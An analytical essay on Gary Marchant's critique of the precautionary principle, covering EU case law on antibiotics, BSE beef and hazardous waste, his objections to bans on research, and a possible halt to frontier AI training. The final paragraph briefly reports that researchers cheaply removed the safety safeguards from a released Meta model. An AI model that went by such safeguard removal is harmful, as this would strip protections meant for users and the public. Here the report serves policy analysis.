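# Gary Marchant's critique of the precautionary principle and its bearing on AI regulation

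## The precautionary principle and the charge that it is too vague to be law

Gary Marchant is a law professor at Arizona State University who trained as a geneticist before becoming a lawyer. Before joining the university in 1999, he practised environmental and administrative law as a partner at Kirkland & Ellis in Washington. Since 2000 he has argued that the precautionary principle is too vague to serve as binding law. He later turned to artificial intelligence, for which he favours soft law, meaning standards, codes and guidelines that set expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce.

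The precautionary principle is the idea that lack of scientific certainty about a harm is no reason to delay protective measures or, in a much stronger version, that it is itself a reason to take them. Official texts differ over which version they adopt. *Arbitrary and Capricious* (Marchant and Mossman, 2005), the fullest statement of Marchant's case, grants that the principle may be the most significant new concept in environmental policy in a quarter of a century, but adds that it may also be the most "reckless, arbitrary, and ill-advised". Marchant's co-author, Kenneth Mossman, was a health physicist at Marchant's university.

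Most accounts trace the principle to West German environmental law of the 1970s and its *Vorsorgeprinzip*. Doan (2025), in *Social Listening and its Issues*, translates the word as "foresight principle" and explains that it combines care about the future with preparing for it. Several marine pollution treaties adopted the idea. It became prominent worldwide in 1992, when the United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro endorsed a version of it and the Maastricht amendments to the European treaties made it a binding part of European environmental policy without defining it. By 2013 it appeared in more than 60 international environmental agreements, according to a task force that Marchant chaired for the Council for Agricultural Science and Technology, CAST (2013).

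### The versions and how they differ

Four texts recur in the debate. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the World Charter for Nature in 1982, and the Rio Declaration followed in 1992. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and wrote the statement that many American supporters prefer. The European Commission published its official explanation of the principle, called a "communication", in 2000.

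| Version | What triggers it | Do costs count? | Does it permit or require action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Possible adverse effects that nobody fully understands | Not mentioned | Requires a halt: the activity "should not proceed" |
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage | Yes: measures must be cost-effective | Permits action: uncertainty is no excuse for delay |
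| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Not mentioned | Requires "precautionary measures" of some kind |
| European Commission (2000) | Uncertain evidence, after a scientific evaluation that gives grounds for concern | Yes: an examination of costs and benefits | Leaves decision-makers a range of measures |

Taken literally, the World Charter would stop every technology, since nobody fully understands the possible effects of any of them. The Rio text is so mild that one supporter of precaution called it "wimpy". Wingspread falls between the two, though Marchant and Mossman quote only one sentence of it beside Rio. The complete text, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity and requires decision-makers to examine all the alternatives, including doing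 nothing.

The Commission came closest to a usable test. Under its communication, precautionary measures must be proportionate, non-discriminatory, consistent with earlier measures and open to review as the science changes. But the Commission did not specify how much evidence of risk triggers the principle or what level of risk is acceptable. It called these political questions that politicians and regulators should answer case by case.

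The wording of the precautionary principle can decide whether a product is banned. Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 deaths and is certain to save 50 lives. If the principle applies to any "possible risk", the regulator bans the product because it could cause 1,000 deaths. Under a version that weighs costs, including lost lives, the regulator compares 10 expected deaths (1% of 1,000) with 50 lives saved and allows the product because it saves a net 40 lives. Expected deaths would equal lives saved only if the chance of disaster were 5%.

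Either regulator can be wrong. In 99 cases out of 100 the product is harmless, and banning it is a false positive, which means regulating a risk that turns out to be absent or trivial. The 50 people it would have saved die. In the remaining case the danger is real, and approving the product is a false negative, which means failing to regulate a real risk. The product then kills 1,000 people and saves 50. A regulator who bans a hundred such products prevents 1,000 deaths on average, but 5,000 people die whom the products would have saved. More precaution always means fewer false negatives and more false positives, and Marchant and Mossman think regulators should aim for the best balance between the two.

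The 50 lives also illustrate a risk-risk trade-off, in which a measure against one risk raises another. Marchant and Mossman's standard example is regulators delaying approval of a life-saving drug while they look into its safety. In such trade-offs, the "possible risk" version contradicts itself, because the ban it requires also endangers people, and a regulator who applies the same wording to the ban must reject it.

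The example favors cost-weighing by supplying the 1% chance. If a regulator knew only that the chance was between 0.1% and 10%, the expected deaths would range from 1 to 100, and the calculation would not show whether to allow the product. The decision also depends on how the regulator weighs the outcomes. Some philosophers read the precautionary principle as the maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. Under maximin, the regulator would ban the product, because a net loss of 950 lives is worse than the loss of 50.

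### Marchant's argument

Marchant thinks some precaution is necessary and that nobody seriously disputes this. The US Environmental Protection Agency adds a margin of safety to its air quality standards to protect against health effects that scientists have not yet found, and agencies usually fill gaps in the data with cautious assumptions. Marchant and Mossman list products whose dangers regulators recognised too late, including asbestos, thalidomide and leaded petrol. They contrast these with scares that led to too much precaution, such as those over saccharin and silicone breast implants. In a short statement on genetically modified food, posted online by the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP 2000), Marchant himself gives reasons for caution: living organisms may be impossible to recall once released, and many people and ecosystems would be exposed. He also accepts there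 that evidence of a hazard can sometimes justify interim measures.

Marchant objects that the principle does not help regulators with the difficult question of how much precaution to take. The Wingspread version, for instance, applies when there is a "threat" of harm. Marchant and Mossman ask whether any threat will do, whether a single study is enough to establish one, and whether its severity matters. Once the principle applies, "precautionary measures" could mean a warning label or a total ban. If regulators hold a product back until there is enough safety data, no version of the principle specifies how much is enough. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reaches the same conclusion through a different argument. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he stresses the psychology behind the principle's appeal and concludes that it "offers no guidance at all".

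In the 2000 statement, Marchant links this gap to the difference between hazard and risk. Hazard is a thing's intrinsic capacity to do harm, while risk also depends on how likely and how large the harm is under real conditions of exposure. Every substance is hazardous in some setting, so a principle based on hazard alone can apply to anything, and the regulator has to choose its targets on other grounds.

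Marchant's boldest claim is that practice will not cure the principle's vagueness. *Arbitrary and Capricious* presents this as a dilemma. If lawmakers specify that regulators must apply some precaution while also considering economic costs and risk-risk trade-offs, the principle describes what regulators already do, and supporters who wanted change lose interest. If lawmakers read it strictly, it becomes a demand for zero risk, which no government could meet. Marchant's earlier article *Biotechnology and the precautionary principle* (2002) makes the same point briefly, calling the ambiguity "irreducible" because the principle would lose much of its support if the ambiguity were resolved.

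That is more a political forecast than a logical point, and events partly bear it out. In its communication, the Commission tried to make the principle more precise, but environmental groups and the principle's supporters in the European Parliament loudly opposed the document's requirement to balance costs and benefits. According to CAST, the Commission then gave up any concerted effort to explain the principle further. Yet the communication stayed in place, and the principle kept its standing in European law even though it had become somewhat more definite.

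Marchant (2003), in *From General Policy to Legal Rule*, says that the precautionary principle's ambiguity "would not be so serious" in a general policy. He objects that the principle has rapidly become a binding legal rule in every jurisdiction that has adopted it. Agencies can then apply it arbitrarily, and reviewing courts have no standard to hold them to. He had pointed out in 2000 that agencies in the United States must follow or articulate "intelligible principles" that confine their discretion, and he thought the precautionary principle fit at most for the preambles of treaties and statutes. Turner and Hartzell (2004) likewise hold that whether the vagueness is a weakness depends on how the principle is meant to be used.

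The principle's move into binding law has a mixed record. Treaty negotiators put it into the operative text of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety in January 2000, where earlier treaties had kept it to the preamble, and did the same that December in the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants. In Europe, the Court of Justice raised it from a provision on the environment to a general principle of EU law, as *Managing the Pandemic* recounts. The Philippines offers an example of the vagueness Marchant criticizes. Its Supreme Court's rules require judges to apply the principle whenever full scientific certainty about an environmental effect is lacking, and its Court of Appeals held, in a passage that *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts* reproduces, that the principle may warrant "either judicial action or inaction".

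International adjudicators have declined to recognise the precautionary principle as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, according to the 2026 review *Precautionary Principle in Adjudicating Uncertainties*. Marchant and Mossman had reported that some theorists believed the principle had already become customary law. The claim that policy turns into binding law therefore describes Europe and a number of national systems well, but international law poorly.

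Marchant and Mossman infer from the principle's vagueness and legal force that decisions will be arbitrary, both in which risks regulators single out and in what they do about them. European governments invoked the principle against genetically modified food but not against organic food, which Marchant and Mossman say has a documented record of illness and death. Norway used it to ban cornflakes with added vitamins. Zambia's president cited it in 2002 when he refused American food aid that contained modified maize, while 2.9 million people were at risk of starvation. Marchant and Mossman selected these striking cases, and a government looking for a pretext could have found one other than the principle. The court of the European Free Trade Association also overturned the cornflakes ban, so judges were able to find a standard after all. A fairer test would examine every decision by some set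 of courts, which Marchant and Mossman went on to attempt.

### Replies to the charge

The legal scholar Elizabeth Fisher thinks critics of this kind mistake a principle for a rule. Under a rule such as a speed limit, anyone who drives above 60 kilometres an hour must pay a fine. A legal principle gives a reason for deciding one way but "does not necessitate a particular decision". Nordgren (2023), who quotes her in *Pandemics and the precautionary principle*, adds that principles are unclear by nature, and that officials make them usable by specifying the threat, the level of uncertainty, the action and the party responsible.

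This answers the complaint that the principle dictates no result. It is less help to a judge who must decide whether an agency has given the reason too much weight. The difficulty appears in Nordgren's own case, in which Sweden's official commission on the COVID-19 pandemic invoked the precautionary principle to criticise the country's slow response, yet was not convinced that extended or repeated lockdowns were necessary. Other governments imposed lockdowns on precautionary grounds. Marchant and Mossman had encountered an earlier form of Fisher's argument, in which supporters likened the principle to the presumption of innocence. But that presumption comes with a standard of proof, guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the precautionary principle has no agreed equivalent.

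Doan answers that other law fills the gap, and argues that it is strange to imagine a court applying the Wingspread Statement as though it overrode every other legal principle and test. EU judges do not allow measures that rest on a purely hypothetical risk. They expect as thorough a scientific assessment as possible, and they treat precautionary measures as provisional and subject to proportionality. This is a good reply to the fear of limitless bans, but it also invites the first half of Marchant's dilemma, because if risk assessment and proportionality set all the limits, one may wonder what the precautionary principle adds.

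In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel answers what he calls the dilemma objection, that the principle is trivial when read weakly and incoherent when read strongly. His defence has three parts. One is a "meta-principle" that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. It rules out methods that cannot produce a decision when the science is uncertain, though it does not select a policy. Cost-benefit analysis, for example, needs numerical probabilities, so it is unsuitable where nobody has them. Industries and officials often cited the lack of proof as grounds for waiting, so even the weak reading is a real constraint that not everyone already obeyed.

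The second part of Steel's account is an adjustable "tripod" of a harm, a level of knowledge and a recommended precaution, which decision-makers fill in for each application. The third part is proportionality, which he splits into two tests. Under the consistency test, the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against that precaution. Under the efficiency test, the regulator should prefer the cheaper of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

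In the case of the invented product, a rule against any possible loss of life fails the consistency test. It cannot justify the ban, because the ban would lead to 50 deaths. A rule against any possible toll of 1,000 deaths passes, because the ban would lead to far fewer. Efficiency might then favour a small supervised release, if that would reveal the danger with less harm. Steel has removed the incoherence, but somebody still has to choose between a threshold of one death and a threshold of 1,000, and the case for a ban depends on that choice. Marchant's worry about official discretion therefore still applies, but more narrowly. Steel also shares some of Marchant's impatience with supporters who treat the principle as a loose collection of ideas, an approach he thinks only helps those who call it empty rhetoric.

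The alternatives to the precautionary principle also leave questions open. Cost-benefit analysis does not specify what a life is worth or how to count harms in the distant future, and "acceptable risk" does not specify who has to accept it. Marchant and Mossman concede that both concepts leave many details unanswered and can produce dramatically different outcomes. But they argue that the precautionary principle is vaguer still, and that regulators have been able to refine the other two concepts over time, whereas the precautionary principle by its nature cannot be made more precise.

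Some defenders of the principle support the first half of that reply. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) argue that the principle is in theory no vaguer than its rivals, but admit that those rivals have accumulated guidance documents and court cases through long use. They think this defect can be fixed by specifying which hazards count, how much evidence is needed, which measures follow and whether they are mandatory.

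The second half is weaker, because a few lines after drawing the contrast, Marchant and Mossman say that regulators and scholars have argued for at least thirty years, without resolution, over how costs should count and what risk is acceptable. The supposedly refined concepts were meant to answer those questions. Marchant also ends his 2003 article by urging regulators to "define the factors that weigh in favor of more or less precaution". He presents this as a way to move beyond the principle in its current form, but it is close to what Nordgren and Sandin mean by specifying the principle.

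The principle's meaning is still unsettled after two more decades of use. Angstadt (2025) expects it to remain valuable in climate litigation before national courts, but finds "considerable diversity" in how it is interpreted and asks judges to state more explicitly what they take it to mean.

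## What Marchant and Mossman found in the European courts

To avoid relying on hand-picked examples, Marchant and Mossman collected all sixty decisions of the European Union's general courts that cited the precautionary principle up to February 2004. Regulators had invoked the principle in hundreds of decisions, opinions and reports, but usually wrote only that they were "taking into account the precautionary principle", without explaining what difference it had made. Marchant and Mossman expected court judgments to be more informative because judges have to examine the reasons behind a regulation when someone challenges it.

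The sixty decisions come from the Court of Justice, the lower Court of First Instance (now the General Court) and advocates general, who give the judges a reasoned but non-binding opinion before judgment. The study leaves out national courts.

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supported the research, paid for the student assistants and published the first edition in 2004. Readers may want to check the work for that reason, and an appendix lists every decision with its coding. The totals in the text match the list, although the list has a few slips. It labels a dispute over mad cow disease as one about hormone-treated beef, and it includes *Eurostock*, a judgment that never mentions the principle, according to one of Marchant and Mossman's accounts.

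### The counts

Marchant and Mossman coded each decision for the precautionary principle's role and for the outcome. The role was "major" if the principle figured expressly in the court's judgment or was one of a party's main arguments, and "minor" if a party or the court raised it but neither condition was met. The outcome was "pro" if the side relying on the principle won a more protective result, and "con" if that side lost. A split ruling counted as "pro" if that side won at least one issue and the rest of the ruling did not cancel the benefit.

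The principle played a major role in 14 decisions, and the side relying on it won 7. It played a minor role in another 46. The courts did not decide the point on its merits in 12 of those, and the side relying on the principle won 25 of the other 34, or about 74%. Marchant and Mossman think it significant that this side won more often when the principle played a minor role. They conclude that the courts use the principle "selectively to produce extreme results in certain cases".

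The comparison cannot support that conclusion. By definition, the principle played no express part in the court's decision in the minor cases, so the 25 wins mostly reflect how judges applied other law. Lawyers may also rely most heavily on a general principle when their more specific arguments are weak, which would lower the success rate in the major cases however consistent the judges were. The numbers are also so small that, if the principle's role had no bearing on who won, chance would produce a gap at least this unusual about 18% of the time (two-sided exact test, p ≈ 0.18).

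That test treats the decisions as independent, and many are not. The sixty decisions come from fifty cases, because Marchant and Mossman count an advocate general's opinion separately from the judgment that follows it. Nine of the 25 minor wins come from a single dispute over obesity drugs. If those nine count as one, the side relying on the principle won 17 of 26, or 65%. Chance would then produce a gap as large as the one that remains about half the time.

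The 14 major decisions come from only ten cases. In one of them, on Denmark's restrictions on food and drink with added vitamins, the advocate general sided with Denmark and the Court of Justice then ruled against it. The study records this as one "pro" and one "con", but judges who reject an adviser's opinion are not being inconsistent.

Marchant and Mossman's argument is stronger when they discuss what the courts wrote. Only one of the sixty decisions, *Artegodan* (2002), tries to define the principle. Under its definition, institutions may act when the existence or extent of a health risk is uncertain, without waiting for the risk to become fully apparent, and health, safety and the environment take precedence over economic interests. Marchant and Mossman find this as open-ended as the other versions. The definition alone would lead a reader to expect the court to uphold the Commission's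 decision to withdraw several obesity drugs, as its scientific committee had recommended. But the court annulled the decision because no new scientific data supported it.

The Court of Justice had already used almost the same wording as this definition in 1998, when it upheld a ban on British beef exports. The EU lawyer Ferri recounts that judgment in *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies*, a 2025 survey of the case law, and treats it as the first real application of the principle. The judgment is missing from Marchant and Mossman's sixty cases because the judges did not use the words "precautionary principle".

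The courts had a recurring formula for what the principle permits, but it does not specify how much evidence a regulator needs, and their language on that question varied. In the Danish vitamins case, the advocate general thought a "plausible" risk was enough, while the Court of Justice required a "real risk" that the latest data sufficiently established. The Court of First Instance had asked for more than an unconfirmed hypothesis but less than full proof.

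### Antibiotics in animal feed

In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, in which national ministers vote on legislation, banned four antibiotics that farmers fed to poultry, pigs and calves in low doses to make them grow faster. Ministers feared that the drugs would breed resistant bacteria, which could pass from animals to people. Two manufacturers sued, Pfizer over virginiamycin and Alpharma over bacitracin zinc.

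The EU's own Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition had found that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health, and was confident that researchers would have time to evaluate any future risk properly before it materialised. Farmers had used bacitracin zinc for more than forty years. The committee had agreed to set up a working group that would report on antibiotic resistance by mid-1999, but the Council acted without waiting for the report.

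The Court of First Instance upheld both bans in 2002. Its *Pfizer* judgment contains the clearest test in the early case law. It sets out the limits on hypothetical risks and scientific assessment that Doan cites in the principle's defence. The court added that the available data must adequately support the regulators' concern, and that regulators need not aim for zero risk. This test is much more definite than one would expect from the vagueness critique.

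Marchant and Mossman reply that the court then ignored its own test. The judges accepted that the Council had relied mainly on the committee's analysis of virginiamycin while rejecting the committee's conclusion. Marchant and Mossman call this "a truly Orwellian twist". They overstate their case when they write that the committee found no risk. It had found no immediate risk, and resistance can build up over years, so a minister could accept the analysis and still decide that waiting was unwise. Their evidence of a zero-risk standard comes mainly from a 1999 interim order by the court's president, and the full judgment rejected that standard.

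*Alpharma* is harder to defend. The committee had given no opinion on bacitracin zinc, so the judges relied on its opinions about the other banned antibiotics and on general reports about resistance. Ferri points to a passage in *Pfizer* that helps explain this leniency. Under that passage, regulators may still act when there is no time for a full assessment, if protection appears essential. Some of the scholars Ferri cites doubt that regulators can ever satisfy the assessment requirement in practice. Others complain that the judges in *Pfizer* behaved like a "super-expert" and went too far into the science.

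The manufacturers also raised a risk-risk trade-off, arguing that the ban would do more harm than good. They said that without antibiotics in their feed, more animals would fall ill, and vets would treat them with drugs such as amoxicillin that matter more to human medicine. Poultry would also have weaker intestines, which would rupture more often during slaughter and contaminate the meat. The court answered that farmers could manage these risks to some extent, that experts disagreed about them, and that weighing them was the regulators' job. Marchant and Mossman read this as permission for regulators to ignore trade-offs, but regulators still have to consider a trade-off that the court leaves to them.

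A review by a panel of experts in 2004, which Marchant and Mossman quote at length and describe as independent, examined what had happened since the ban:

- **Animal health:** Vets prescribed markedly more of the antibiotics that veterinary and human medicine share, as the manufacturers had predicted.
- **Resistance:** Bans may reduce resistant bacteria in animals and perhaps in some healthy people who eat them.
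- **Human infections:** If the ban made the amount of bacteria on chickens even modestly more variable, it would cause far more infections than the resistant ones it might prevent. The panel wondered whether this could help explain a rise in *Campylobacter* food poisoning in Europe.

Marchant and Mossman conclude that the bans may create greater health risks than they prevent. The panel observed the rise in prescriptions, but the claim of extra human infections rests on a conditional statement and a question about a possible cause, and the review appeared only about five years after the Council adopted the ban. Showing net harm would require comparing the resistant infections that the ban prevented with the other infections it caused, and Marchant and Mossman cite no such comparison. More prescriptions for sick animals also don't necessarily mean that farmers used more antibiotics overall,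 since they had stopped giving these four drugs to healthy animals.

### British beef

In 1996 the British government announced a probable link between BSE, or mad cow disease, and a fatal brain disease in people. Within days the European Commission banned exports of British beef. It allowed them again from August 1999, but only for deboned meat from cattle between six and thirty months old. France kept its embargo. The French food safety agency considered the remaining risk plausible, though impossible to quantify, and an EU expert group could not agree on the French concerns. Some of the group's members suspected that cattle might infect one another by contact, as well as through feed or from mother to calf.

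France still lost its challenge to the end of the ban, which the Court of Justice dismissed as inadmissible because the Commission had not formally refused to reconsider. When the Commission sued France for keeping the embargo, the Court held that a member state cannot defend itself by arguing that the decision it disobeyed was unlawful. France's side also lost a case that British farmers brought in France, in which the advocate general concluded that the deadline for contesting the decision had passed.

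Marchant and Mossman call these grounds technicalities and infer that the judges wanted to restore trade. But deadlines and admissibility rules apply whatever principle a party invokes, and a judge who enforces them has not decided how much precaution the law requires. To show a political motive, Marchant and Mossman would need cases in which the same court relaxed the same rules for a party it favoured, and they do not offer any.

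Marchant and Mossman also emphasize the Court's remark that the label "precautionary principle" had "added nothing" to France's arguments. The Court was answering a complaint that the commissioners had voted to sue France without knowing that France relied on the principle. The Court replied that the commissioners already knew about France's concerns over scientific uncertainty and public health. The remark suggests that invoking the principle by name made little difference, but the Court did not rule that the principle is meaningless.

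France did win one BSE case, in 2003, when the Court held that the Commission had to observe its inspection deadlines strictly because the disease was so serious. Marchant and Mossman see this as a sudden switch to a strict standard, but this was a different dispute, in which France was asking the Commission to follow the safeguards in its own export scheme.

### Waste without prior listing

*Fornasar* (2000) comes closest to the harm critics of vague law usually fear, that people cannot know in advance what the law forbids. Italian authorities prosecuted a company over waste that appeared neither on the EU's list of hazardous wastes nor in Italy's own rules. An EU directive allowed member states to classify other wastes as hazardous if those wastes had certain dangerous properties, provided the states notified the Commission for review.

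The advocate general argued that fixing the list of dangers in advance would violate the precautionary principle, because authorities must be able to respond to risks that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. The Court of Justice also cited the principle and held that member states, including their courts, could treat unlisted waste as hazardous as long as they notified the Commission afterwards. The Commission had objected to this reading.

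Marchant and Mossman overstate the ruling when they conclude that the Court abolished "fair notice", the right to know how the government interprets a rule before it enforces that rule. The directive published the properties that make waste hazardous, and a company could test its waste against them. But a firm that had relied on the official lists could now face prosecution, and the judges used the precautionary principle to reach that result. Of the three disputes, this one best supports the argument that the principle is unsuitable as binding law.

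### A simpler explanation

Marchant and Mossman see no obvious criterion for when the courts enforced the principle and when they set it aside. One possible explanation is that the courts deferred to the EU's own institutions. The table covers the eight final judgments in which Marchant and Mossman coded the principle as playing a major role. It leaves out advocates general's opinions and the interim order in *Pfizer*.

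| Judgment | Dispute | Did the side relying on precaution win? | Did the court side with the Commission or Council? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fornasar* (2000) | Unlisted hazardous waste | Yes | No |
| *Greenpeace France* (2000) | Approval of modified maize | No | Yes |
| *Commission v France* (2001) | British beef | No | Yes |
| *Pfizer* (2002) | Virginiamycin | Yes | Yes |
| *Alpharma* (2002) | Bacitracin zinc | Yes | Yes |
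| *Artegodan* (2002) | Obesity drugs | No | No |
| *National Farmers' Union* (2002) | British beef | No | Yes |
| *Commission v Denmark* (2003) | Added vitamins | No | Yes |

The side relying on precaution won three of the eight cases, while the Commission or Council won six. The Court also sided with the Commission on beef, letting it impose the export ban in the 1998 judgment and later letting it lift the ban. In another Danish case, on food additives, the Court explained that where the EU has harmonised the rules, the EU legislature applies the precautionary principle and member states may not invoke it on their own.

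Eight judgments are too few to prove a rule, and two of them do not fit. Still, the courts' deference to regulators makes the results look less capricious than Marchant and Mossman suggest. It also supports another of their complaints, that judicial review does little to restrain EU regulators. The Court of Justice checked only whether the institutions had made a "manifest error", so a regulator could win whether it banned a product or permitted it.

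### Case law and studies since 2004

In *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union*, Garnett and Parsons (2017) of Cranfield University later examined eight EU directives and regulations, three regulatory decisions and four court judgments. They rated each by the severity of the possible harm, the evidence required and the action that followed. They found no consistent standard in the legislation, classing three items as strong applications of the principle, three as moderate and two as weak. The regulatory decisions and judgments were more consistent, and five of the seven were weak applications, in which the decision-maker required firm evidence before allowing a restriction.

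The clearest exception was the 1998 beef judgment, where the possible harm was a fatal disease. More generally, Garnett and Parsons found that decision-makers accepted weaker evidence when the threat to human health was severe, which is sensible rather than arbitrary. But Garnett and Parsons agree with Marchant and Mossman that the trigger for using the principle is poorly defined.

Garnett and Parsons reviewed only four judgments and picked them to illustrate a range of issues, so their results do not show how often each approach occurs. The pesticide maker Syngenta funded the work, but Garnett and Parsons used Marchant and Mossman's book "with caution, because of potential selection biases" when choosing judgments to review.

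In *Gowan* (2010), the Court of Justice upheld severe restrictions on the pesticide fenarimol, although the Commission's earlier risk assessment and draft proposal had indicated little harm. In *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* (The Regulatory Review), Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law, objected that the judges recited the conditions in *Pfizer* without checking whether the Commission had met them. He would keep the principle, but wants courts to examine the scientific process behind a decision and how the decision relates to that process.

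The Court has scrutinised member states more closely when they have acted alone. In 2004 it ruled against Dutch limits on fortified foods because the authorities had not produced enough scientific data. In *Fidenato* (2017) it effectively ruled out an Italian restriction on growing modified maize. The EU had authorised the maize, and its rules allowed national emergency measures only against an evident and serious risk.

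Challengers have also used the principle to argue that the EU was not cautious enough, and Sweden won such a case in 2007. The Commission had approved the weedkiller paraquat, but Sweden produced field studies in which workers' exposure exceeded the legal limit. The Court of First Instance annulled the approval, holding that solid evidence raising reasonable doubts about a substance's safety justifies refusing it, even if the science remains uncertain. The judges could be firm because the legislation gave them a numerical limit to apply. France later challenged looser controls on brain diseases in sheep and goats but lost because the judges considered the remaining risk to people very low.

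*Blaise* (2019) began when French activists faced prosecution for defacing containers of glyphosate weedkiller. The French court asked the Court of Justice whether the EU's pesticide regulation respects the precautionary principle, given that manufacturers supply the safety tests and that products mix several chemicals. The Court of Justice found nothing wrong with the regulation, which requires authorities to check manufacturers' data and to consider how ingredients act together. It reviewed the rules as written, so it did not decide whether authorities follow them in practice.

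Ferri finds that EU judges increasingly treat precaution as part of proportionality, the test of whether a measure goes further than it needs to. In *BASF Agro* (2018), the General Court described the duty to assess a precautionary measure's impact as a specific expression of proportionality. This gives judges a familiar standard, but it also recalls Marchant's prediction that a principle limited by ordinary legal tests would add little to them. Ferri thinks precaution still adds something, because it gives authorities more discretion when they balance a possible emergency against the burden of preventing it. The same discretion was at issue well beyond food and pesticides in *Nordic Info* (2023), which concerned Belgium's travel restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

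## Bans and pauses: Marchant's objections and how far they reach AI

The European cases concerned products that companies sold or wanted to sell. In *The Problems with Forbidding Science* (2009), Marchant and his co-author L. L. Pope asked whether the law should also stop research itself. Governments already limit how scientists work, for example to protect human subjects, but they have seldom prohibited a line of inquiry because of the knowledge it might produce. Marchant and Pope saw growing support for such prohibitions and urged "extreme caution" before adopting them.

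### Five objections to forbidding research

A ban in one country may only move the research to another. Some prominent stem cell scientists had already left for places with looser rules. An international ban would prevent this, but governments struggle to agree on one. At the United Nations, every country on record wanted to prohibit the cloning of babies, but the effort failed because they disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. Even within one country, inspectors have trouble finding out what a private laboratory is doing, especially when the same work has both peaceful and harmful uses.

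Legislators also draft bans badly. After the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, lawmakers in at least 26 American states introduced bills against human cloning, using at least 14 different definitions of it. Bills in five states defined it as creating a human being from the cells of a genetically identical one "through asexual reproduction". Marchant and Pope point out that this wording would apparently have outlawed identical twins but not the technique that produced Dolly.

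Bans can block benefits that nobody foresaw. The discovery of insulin came out of an 1889 experiment on the pancreas by two German scientists studying digestion. Dangerous research may also produce defences against its own dangers, as when biotechnology yields treatments for engineered diseases. Marchant and Pope admit that surprises can also be unwelcome. Ian Wilmut's team cloned Dolly to breed sheep with medicinal proteins in their milk, but the work also brought human cloning closer.

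A ban can remain law long after the reasons for it no longer hold. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which prohibited any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Legislators at the time thought that carcinogens were rare, but scientists soon had evidence that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, and that almost every additive contained traces of a possible carcinogen. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts held that only Congress could change the rule, and Congress did not do so until 1996.

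The last objection is political capture. Almost everyone supported a ban on reproductive cloning, but from 2001 many members of Congress held it up because they wanted to prohibit therapeutic cloning at the same time. Marchant and Pope add that in a crisis politicians favour quick, visible action over attention to its long-term effects.

The laws and negotiations in these examples all went wrong. Marchant and Pope mention that Germany and France banned research that could lead to reproductive cloning, but they do not examine whether those bans worked. Their evidence shows how prohibitions can fail, but it is not enough to estimate how often they do.

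Instead of bans, Marchant and Pope recommend controlling harmful applications, restricting publication in some cases, and relying on codes that scientists help to write. Their best-known example is the guidelines on recombinant DNA, or gene splicing, that came out of the Asilomar conference in 1975. But scientists had agreed to suspend some recombinant DNA experiments before the conference. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, count this research among twelve historical moratoria. A voluntary pause can therefore be part of the self-regulation that Marchant and Pope admire, and their objections apply mainly to pauses imposed by law.

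### What Marchant has said about AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,000 people had signed when Hendrix reported on the letter in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (2023). InformationWeek's *Citing Risks to Humanity, AI and Tech Leaders Demand Pause on AI* reported that the signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and that governments would impose if the laboratories failed to agree. In October 2025 the institute organised a second call, for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence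 Ban* (2025) reported that the prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such AI safely and controllably.

Marchant has made no known statement on either call, so applying his 2009 objections to them is an inference. He did comment on AI legislation in July 2021, three months after the European Commission proposed its AI Act, in an interview the Carnegie Council published as *Approches non contraignantes de la gouvernance de l'IA* (2021). He called the contrast between national approaches "an interesting experiment" and did not predict the result. He said that Europe's "very heavy-handed approach" to biotechnology had left it with basically no biotechnology industry, and that European officials did not want to repeat that with AI. His claim about the industry was an exaggeration, since Germany's BioNTech had brought a COVID-19 vaccine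 to market months earlier.

Marchant also said in the interview that he was not against hard law, which he expected to arrive in small steps. He praised AI's critics for being more constructive than the opponents of biotechnology, who in his view had wanted to reject that technology altogether. In September he wrote in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that governments often enact hard law before people understand the subject or agree about it, and that national borders limit its reach.

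Marchant was blunter in July 2024, when he told ASU News in *Exploring the intersection of law and technology* (2024) that Congress was "institutionally incapable" of providing an effective legal framework for AI and that any statute would be obsolete "by the time the ink dries". He expected the courts to settle the legal questions over several years. That expectation is in tension with the 2009 article, in which he and Pope described courts as deliberately conservative and warned that a ruling may be out of date on the day a judge issues it.

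These remarks repeat the worries about drafting, repeal and national borders, but they concern AI legislation in general. None of them addresses a halt.

### Testing the objections on a halt to frontier training

A halt on frontier training, which means building the most capable models, would be easier to enforce than a halt on biology research. Marchant and Pope explain that biologists can do dangerous work with relatively little equipment, whereas the nuclear research of earlier decades was easier to monitor. Frontier training is closer to nuclear research in this respect because it depends on large data centres full of specialised chips. Inspectors could find the data centres, but they would need access to know whether the machines were training a new model or running an old one.

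That advantage disappears once training ends. In their 2024 article *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin note that anyone can run a large language model on a consumer computer, "leaving no signature". They also describe an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about $200 removing the safeguards from a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. A halt to training would leave such models in circulation.

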